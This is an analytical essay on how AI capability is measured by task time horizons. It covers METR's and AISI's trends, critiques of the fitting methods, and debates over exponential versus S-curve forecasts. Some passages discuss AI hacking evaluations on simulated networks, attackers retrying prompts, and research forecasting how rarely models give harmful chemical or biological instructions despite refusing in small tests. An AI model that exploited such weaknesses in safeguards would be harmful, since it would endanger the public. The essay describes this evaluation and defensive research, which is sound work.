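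METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure with no upper limit. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. The time people needed strongly predicted whether a model succeeded. METR attributes this to models having more trouble stringing together many actions than carrying out any single one. The paper of the same title (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

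A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and a model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. These people are contractors with about five years' experience on average who know little about the project beforehand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody familiar with the project might do it much faster.

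### The formula

METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task depends on the task's human time t in this way:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. METR estimates h and β separately for each model by finding the values that best fit its successes and failures. The length of task that the model completes with probability p is then

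h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

which for 80% becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose its 80% horizon was 70 minutes. The 50% horizon is then about 10.3 times as long, so the slope β is ln 4/ln 10.3, or about 0.6, which is gentle. The model would complete about 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

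The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This matters when an attacker can easily try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would give a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the model can't do a third of the tasks, more attempts won't raise its success rate much above 67%.

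### Seven months, then four, then 3.6

In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised the tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tests left the trend since 2019 unchanged, although METR still had to use old results for the earliest models. Over shorter periods they made progress look faster:

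| Models included | Tests | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time is shorter when measured from a later starting date, which suggests that progress sped up. It is also shorter with the revised tests, although the models had not changed. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the revised tests better but thinks they probably measure a slightly different mixture of difficulties.

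The tests then became too easy. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor, with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had since joined METR, judged the forecast much too conservative but did not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model that solves nearly all the long tasks leaves too few failures to show where its ability runs out, so the results set a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper one. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

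On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) gives the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but most of the human times for them are estimates. In January, too, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

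### Weaker results where judgement matters

METR's update also included tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for them yet.

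Records of ordinary work show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. Naam calculated that the 80% horizon on these tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

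The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because METR did not measure the longer horizons in this comparison. Naam relies on estimates that other people had converted from a separate index of capability. Critics also objected, as Naam notes, that tasks nobody could have completed would shorten a company's internal horizon. The direction of the gap is easier to believe, because OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

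One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score, and a computer can score a program or a mathematical answer immediately. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and notes that tasks with less checkable answers may not have sped up in the same way. Breaking into a computer is closer to programming in this respect, since the attacker either gets in or does not. Persuasion is in between, because a computer can record a click or a change of opinion automatically, but each record requires a person and is very noisy.

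### The cyber trend

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to hacking. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by working out what a program does without its source code. AISI reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) appeared. Over two years, a horizon of 16 minutes grows to about two hours at the first rate and about nine hours at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*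 leaves open whether they are exceptions or the beginning of a faster trend.

AISI could not measure how far these two models were above the trends. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed the limit on how much the model could write.

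That limit is 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI sets it to compare old and new models on equal terms, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. A well-funded attacker would not have to accept such a limit. In larger tests AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and expects that models would still improve with more. Recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so the limit probably hides some of the growth between generations as well as lowering every horizon.

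AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It has only a few human times for the six longest tasks, which have the most influence on the newest models' horizons. Those horizons are too long if the six tasks happen to be unusually easy for a language model, and too short if they are unusually hard.

Some checks support the February estimate. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The two organisations used different tasks, so a few unusual tasks in either set cannot explain the agreement. But the estimates are only partly independent, because the models largely overlap and programming skill helps with both kinds of task.

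The larger tests, called cyber ranges, do not depend on how long humans take. Each is a simulated company network that a model must attack in many steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The new Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It did better than the version AISI had tested earlier under the same name, so capability can jump without the release of a new model. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The results are evidence of capability, but a real company with security staff would be a harder target.

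AISI describes its exponential curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The curve summarises how well a small number of models performed and when they appeared. It leaves out the computing power, data and training methods that produced them, so it gives no reason to expect the next model to fall on it. People disagree about whether other evidence does.

### How much the horizons depend on the method

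The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 can fall when the model's results improve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry (2026) changed the data so that the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimated 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours.

This happens because the formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. Fitting these unlikely failures makes the slope gentler. The same slope applies to the longest tasks, where there are few results to correct it, and this raises the 50% horizon. Without the failures, β rises from about 0.6 to more than 0.9, the 50% horizon falls, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours. Barry tried many other reasonable curves, and for Opus 4.6 the results differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

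A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. METR has published about 15% of its tasks and keeps the rest private. Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, 40% lower than on the full set. Almost all of the difference came from a few public tasks in which a model has to improve a piece of machine-learning software. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 did well on other tasks of this type. Barry therefore suspects that the drop mostly reflects noise in the estimates.

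The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates METR uses when it has no measured time are within a factor of 4. Many of the tasks listed as longest are probably there because noise made their times too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

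Most of these alternatives fall within METR's published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of formula.

A more basic objection is that METR's formula assumes each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI by the same amount, which may not be true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the formula's straight line with a curve whose slope could vary. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes 3.

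As a result, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures of how well each predicted results on held-out tasks. It changed the horizons most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. Progress in that period was smaller than the chart suggests. Since the best models have long passed 30 minutes, the correction doesn't make recent doublings less impressive.

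Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. METR's formula does not use the models' release dates, so it could not have produced the trend by itself. But they see no reason to assume that the same relation between length and difficulty holds for tasks longer than those in the collection, which end at about 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again, in which case a small improvement in the models would raise horizons sharply, or it could rise more steeply and slow the growth of horizons.

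### Why the doubling time is steadier

An error in the human times can make every horizon wrong without changing the doubling time. If METR's contractors took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. On a logarithmic chart, all the points would move up by the same distance, so the slope of the line through them would stay the same.

In November 2026, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler tested this on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty that this leaves out, including people's failed attempts and the tasks that nobody completed. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a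 factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

This result is reassuring about errors that affect short and long tasks alike, but an error that grows with task length would still change the slope. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger contractors, a possibility that could not be tested with the available data. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. If Barry is right that many of the longest task times are overestimates, the true growth is slower.

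The analysis also used METR's existing tasks. When METR changed the tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A doubling time of roughly four months is therefore better supported than any particular time horizon, but only for tasks like METR's and AISI's.

### The unit and the shape of the curve

The same progress can look exponential in one unit and appear to be running out in another. Suppose that a model's 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months and that β stays at 0.6. The table shows its success rate on tasks that take a person one hour:

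| Months | 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 30% |
| 7.2 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 14.4 | 4 hours | 70% |
| 21.6 | 16 hours | 84% |
| 28.8 | 64 hours | 92% |

The horizon quadruples in every row, while the gain in the success rate shrinks from 20 points to 8. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that progress was slowing.

METR's exponential trend is roughly a straight line when progress is measured in a third unit, ability. METR's formula contains the logarithm of the horizon h, so if models' ability rises by the same amount each month, ln h also rises by a constant amount and h grows exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score of this kind for each model, and the scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. Lewis would object to reading much into the shape of any of these curves, because nobody has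 shown that one unit of ability is the same size everywhere on the scale.

It is also hard to tell whether persuasion is growing more slowly than cyber capability, because the two are measured in different units and against different variables. In the Levers trials, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points of belief shift. The cyber horizon grows tenfold in a year, but it measures tasks by how long they take people, and its growth is tracked over calendar time rather than computing power.

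Persuasion can be measured in a unit that behaves more like task length. Between the Levers trials and similar experiments about a year later, the belief shift from models told to use facts rose by 3.3 points. If each doubling of the number of claims in a conversation adds about 2.6 points, as the comparison with debaters suggested, that rise is equivalent to making 2.4 times as many claims. Measured in equivalent claims, persuasion therefore more than doubled in about a year, although the belief shift itself grew by about a third.

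Points are a closer measure of harm for persuasion, where harm depends on how many people change their minds and by how much. Neither unit closely measures the harm from hacking. A break-in that takes an expert an hour may expose more private records than one that takes a month, so doubling the horizon does not mean the damage doubles. A longer horizon gives a model access to targets that previously required more sustained work than it could manage.

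Task length also doesn't measure how often a task is repeated. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By the same rule, a chatbot that runs the same ten-minute fraud on a million people is doing a ten-minute task, and the number of victims could grow a thousandfold without changing the chatbot's time horizon.

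## Whether a growth curve can be extended

If AISI's curve for hacking continued, a model would be able to do a working month of expert hacking (about 167 hours) roughly 44 months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reaching that length from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes would take about 9.3 doublings, at 4.7 months each. At AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months per doubling, it would take more than six years.

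An argument of this kind has four premises: task length tracks the danger that people care about; past results follow a simple curve closely enough to identify it; whatever caused the growth will continue; and the threshold, here a month of work, lies within the range where the curve holds. Forecasts of persuasion or any other harmful capability need the same premises.

### When the measure and the danger come apart

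In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a reward model's score kept rising after the true reward began to fall. Benchmark scores can be misleading in the same way if developers train models on tasks that are more like the benchmark than like ordinary work.

The size of the resulting error depends on how the gap changes. Naam calculated a 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, between horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and those in OpenAI's internal work. If the internal horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach any given length about 18 months later than forecast, but the forecast would otherwise be sound. If it grows more slowly, as Naam found, the delay is greater for longer horizons.

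Models can also keep improving after a test can no longer measure their progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR's tasks had the same problem with time horizons above 16 hours. A flat stretch at the top of a chart may therefore reflect the limit of the test rather than of the models.

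Even the definition of a model's horizon can greatly change the curve. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so one could define the horizon as the task length at which the model starts to do worse than people. Once the model's success rate falls no faster with length than people's does, the two rates may hardly ever cross. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from a horizon calculated relative to human success. The figure is about 840,000 years, for a model whose horizon METR would have given in hours. Nobody should expect the model to complete a task that long, but extrapolating these relative horizons would give a very different forecast from the same test results.

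### Why early data does not reveal a ceiling

Suppose that two quantities start at 1 and initially double every four months. One grows exponentially. The other follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, which means that its growth rate falls in proportion to the room it has left. Its value after t months is

100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t/4)).

| Months | Exponential | S-curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
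| 12 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.07 |
| 24 | 64 | 39 | 1.63 |
| 36 | 512 | 84 | 6.1 |

After a year the two curves differ by 7%. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that the true value could have been less than half the estimate or more than five times as high. ErnestScribbler found that just including the uncertainty in the human times makes METR's intervals 14% wider, twice the gap between the curves.

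The S-curve falls to half the exponential's value at about month 27, when it also reaches half its ceiling and its absolute growth begins to slow. If measurements are accurate only to a factor of two, measuring a single model before then would not reveal the ceiling.

Averaging over many models reduces random error but doesn't solve the problem, because analysts have to estimate the doubling time from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential can closely match an S-curve for a long time. An exponential that doubles every 4.5 months is within 13% of the S-curve at all seven points when the two are compared every four months for the first two years. At month 36, however, the exponential reaches 283, while the S-curve is at 84 and will never pass 100.

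The early data contains even less information about the height of the ceiling. If the ceiling were 10,000 instead of 100, the S-curve would stand at 7.99 after a year and would reach its turning point in month 53. A hundredfold error about the ceiling therefore moves the turning point by only 27 months, even though it changes the final level by a factor of 100.

### An S-curve that had already turned

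*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) challenged METR's exponential trend by fitting an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also fitted an S-curve, to earlier data, and had put the turning point far in the future.

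This S-curve implies a limit for the horizon, because an S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the turning point. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of LessWrong posts, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and Grok 4 had one of 1 hour 50 minutes. The turning point fell between the two models' releases in April and July 2025, so the ceiling must have been between three and four hours.

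METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was available in January but was not in the paper's data, was already about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

The S-curve had appeared to fit past data much better than the exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. If the unit is minutes, the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so that a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons themselves and compared both curves on that scale. A 10% error is then 12 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon, but 24 seconds for GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes. Once squared, the 12-minute error counts 900 times as much as the 24-second one, so the result depends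 on a handful of recent models.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. Fitting only one of the curves to logarithms can reverse the conclusion. On METR's data up to GPT-5, an exponential fits better than a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date) when both are fitted to the horizons themselves, with total squared errors of 0.11 and 0.21. The hyperbola had seemed better because, again, only the exponential was fitted to logarithms, which gave it an error of 1.29.

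### One S-curve on top of another

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which calculates a system's capability by multiplying the ability of the underlying language model by the extra ability it gains from training to reason in steps. Each factor follows its own S-curve. In their fit, the underlying ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

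They also prove a theorem about such products. Take k S-curves of equal steepness, with turning points spaced evenly at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, and multiply them together. Well before its turning point, each curve grows like e^x, where x is time. The product therefore grows like e^(kx) at first. Each time one of the curves flattens, it stops contributing, and the growth rate drops by one step. Between the first turning point and the last, the product is roughly

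exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²),

and after the last it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. With three curves and an initial doubling time of 4 months, for example, the doubling time would lengthen to about 6 months, then to 12, and then growth would all but stop.

The theorem explains how a series of separate technologies can produce a long run of rapid growth that eventually ends. But it assumes that the number of technologies is fixed and that all of them are growing from the start. Under those conditions doubling times can only lengthen, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened since 2019. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data doesn't have this problem, because it includes reasoning only for the AI models that have it. But if reasoning could arrive partway through, another technology might too. Ge and colleagues say that progress will level off unless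 there is another breakthrough of similar size, and that only knowledge of the field can settle whether to expect one.

Ge and colleagues projected that growth would level off, and their projection was too low. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes gives about 10 hours by November 2026, and Ge and colleagues' curve would have given less. In tests that Kinniment and colleagues reported that month, the best models reached about a working week, more than either curve predicted. Ge and colleagues had not set out to make a precise forecast, and considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their broader point, that forecasts from this data are fragile, also applies to their own curve.

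### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander, who wrote "Sort by Controversial", replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Alexander accepts that every exponential flattens in the end. For example, propellers, turbojets and later engines each reached a limit, and the airspeed record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour when nobody had enough reason to build something faster. Alexander thinks the mistake is to assume that the flattening is about to begin. He puts the Wharton paper first on a list of such mistakes, which also includes United Nations forecasters who kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off and energy forecasters who kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power.

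Alexander picked these examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed. The reply's more useful advice is to forecast from a trend's causes where they are known. For example, somebody who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict when an epidemic will peak. For AI, forecasters understand some of the causes, such as data centre construction, but not others, such as how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has.

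The calculation behind it is short. Suppose that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that is seven years old will end within two years only if more than 7/9 of its life is over, and the chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. In general, a trend of age t ends within a further time s with probability s/(t + s). The chance reaches one half when s equals t, so the median forecast for AI is another seven years. (Alexander calls this the average, but under this rule the average is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long.)

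The result depends on a prior, an assumption made before looking at any data, about how long trends last. The rule corresponds to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a trend reaches a given age falls as a power of that age. If the power is 1, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 22%. If it is 2, the chance is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and if it is one half, the chance is 12%. METR's data gives no reason to prefer one of these powers, and Alexander admits not knowing what the distribution would mean for AI. The rule also assumes that the trend is observed at a random moment, which is questionable because people tend to start arguing about a trend once it has become spectacular.

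The trend may also be less than seven years old. Alexander counts from 2019, but states the rule in terms of the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's doubling time shortened from about seven months to about four around 2024. If the faster trend is the relevant one, it was about two years old in May 2026, and under the rule it had a 50% chance of changing within another two years. That change could be another speedup, like the one that ended the seven-month trend.

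Lindy's law is still a fair reply to someone who has no model of AI progress but is sure that progress will stop next year. It is far too imprecise to predict when AI will cross any given threshold.

### Curves that reach infinity

Other forecasters have expected growth to be faster than exponential. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, came with a forecasting model that gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for all the doublings is

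4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point regardless of its starting level. A model with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes.

Critics objected that the forecast then depends entirely on the 10% figure, which the original model treated as exactly known. At 5% the curve becomes infinite in 90 months, and at 15% it does so in 30. METR's data could not settle the matter, because two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the 2025 data almost equally well, yet by 2030 one was infinite and the other had reached a value of a few months.

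A curve with an impossible endpoint can still be a reasonable approximation over a short stretch, and the forecasters used it only up to the point at which AI could replace human programmers. Acceleration also has a plausible cause, since AI can help develop better AI. But the forecasters added that effect separately, on top of the accelerating curve, so it can't also justify the curve.

The early evidence was unfavourable. In August 2025, tdo posted results showing that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that a graph accompanying *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of that year. The graph was only a rough illustration of the model, but the gap was large. Even in early 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. In November, Naam calculated that the horizons in the original scenario were 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work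 and 114 times as long as those in Google's.

On another measure the scenario may have been too slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

### Forecasts that events overtook

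Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. This was close to a straightforward extrapolation. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra went higher because growth had recently looked faster. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, half the forecast. With about ten months left, even a seven-month doubling time would raise that to 32 hours by the end of the year, and a four-month doubling time would raise it to 68. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

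By November the best models had reached about 40 hours, at the upper end of the original range. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would take nearly five more months to reach 100 hours, so the revised forecast may turn out too high, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

A forecast for a different ability failed more quickly. Researchers had used results from 2019 to April 2026 to predict how long a task a model could do without writing out its reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning) estimates that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly everything in the test, but even the low end of the paper's wider range,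 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

Forecasts have also been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably strong arguments that much larger training runs would bring the horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

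These cases can't show whether forecasts in general run high or low, because there are too few of them and they are well known for being wrong. A long record of forecasts with known outcomes would help, but Sarma and colleagues report that the field doesn't have one. They advise governments to use forecasts as they use military scenarios, preparing for several plausible futures instead of relying on one date.

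### Whether the causes will last

If forecasters cannot identify the curve from the data, they have to rely on knowledge of what produces the growth. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's overall capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. If each triples every year, their product grows ninefold a year and doubles every 3.8 months. If spending on computers then levels off and only the algorithms keep improving, the doubling time rises to 7.6 months. Growth remains exponential, but a forecast based on the old rate soon becomes badly wrong.

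Some causes of growth have a foreseeable limit. Reinforcement learning for reasoning began as a small share of total computing power, so developers could increase it much faster than the total. If it starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows threefold, it will take up all the computing power in just under four years. After that, it can grow no faster than the total. This is a good reason to expect the recent pace to slow at some point, although METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

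Meanwhile, AI's acceleration of research may be becoming the main cause of growth. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

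Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the estimate is right, a constant amount of help from AI would speed up progress only temporarily. Cotra explains that faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, while the number of human researchers grows no more quickly than before, so help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the faster pace.

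### How far away the threshold is

An error in the doubling time matters more the further one extends the curve. Growing from a horizon of 40 hours to a working month requires about two doublings, which would take 7 months at METR's latest rate and 14 at its original one. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours requires between five and six doublings from the same starting point, or 20 months at the latest rate and 40 at the original.

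At such lengths, task length may stop being a useful measure. Nguyen and Fithian left open whether difficulty levels off for tasks longer than METR's, and Cotra gives a reason why it could. A project that would take one person a month can usually be split into parts, and one that would take years nearly always can, whereas several people can't share the search for a single bug because each step depends on the last. If models can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and divide the work while others carried it out, and together they might keep making progress on projects of any size. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without much improvement in the models.

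Cotra doubts this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need, which would avoid counting many short tasks as one long one. The month-long threshold in the hacking forecast could arrive much sooner than 44 months or considerably later, depending on how well an intrusion divides into parts.

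Growth in persuasion has a known limit when beliefs are measured on a 100-point scale, because someone who starts in the middle can move by at most 50 points. The models that competed with debaters shifted beliefs by 13.9 points on average. If that figure grew by a third every year, it would pass 50 in about four and a half years, so growth among people who start in the middle must slow before then. For them, a threshold above 50 points can't be reached, however well the curve fits past results.

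### An extrapolation that researchers could check

Extending a curve works better when researchers can test the extension many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a model's responses to one set of queries to predict the worst results from a much larger set. Developers need such predictions because they typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and the public may then send it billions every day.

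A query that gets a refusal every time in a short test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance p the query's elicitation probability. For a particular harmful answer, they could calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the answer to appear. They then converted each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

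which rises as p rises.

The next step uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, the largest values follow the same pattern, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. If the scores belong to this class, the score that only one query in n exceeds rises linearly with ln n. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extended it to a larger n. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries.

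Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.0045% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.67%. Between the two, −ln p halves from 10 to 5. It should halve again to 2.5 for the worst query in 10,000 (a p of 8%), and to 1.25 for the worst in 100,000 (a p of 29%). A developer who tested 1,000 queries might never see the harmful answer, yet should expect some query in a deployment of 100,000 to produce it more than a quarter of the time.

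Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, they had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They used some of the queries to make the forecast and others to check it. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% of predictions were that close.

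A factor of ten is a generous margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% within a factor of ten comes from the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The average error in p itself was always below 0.02, so those misses were mostly on tiny probabilities. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

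Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic version that counted any useful instructions as a success, not just one specified answer. This required them to sample many replies to each query. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

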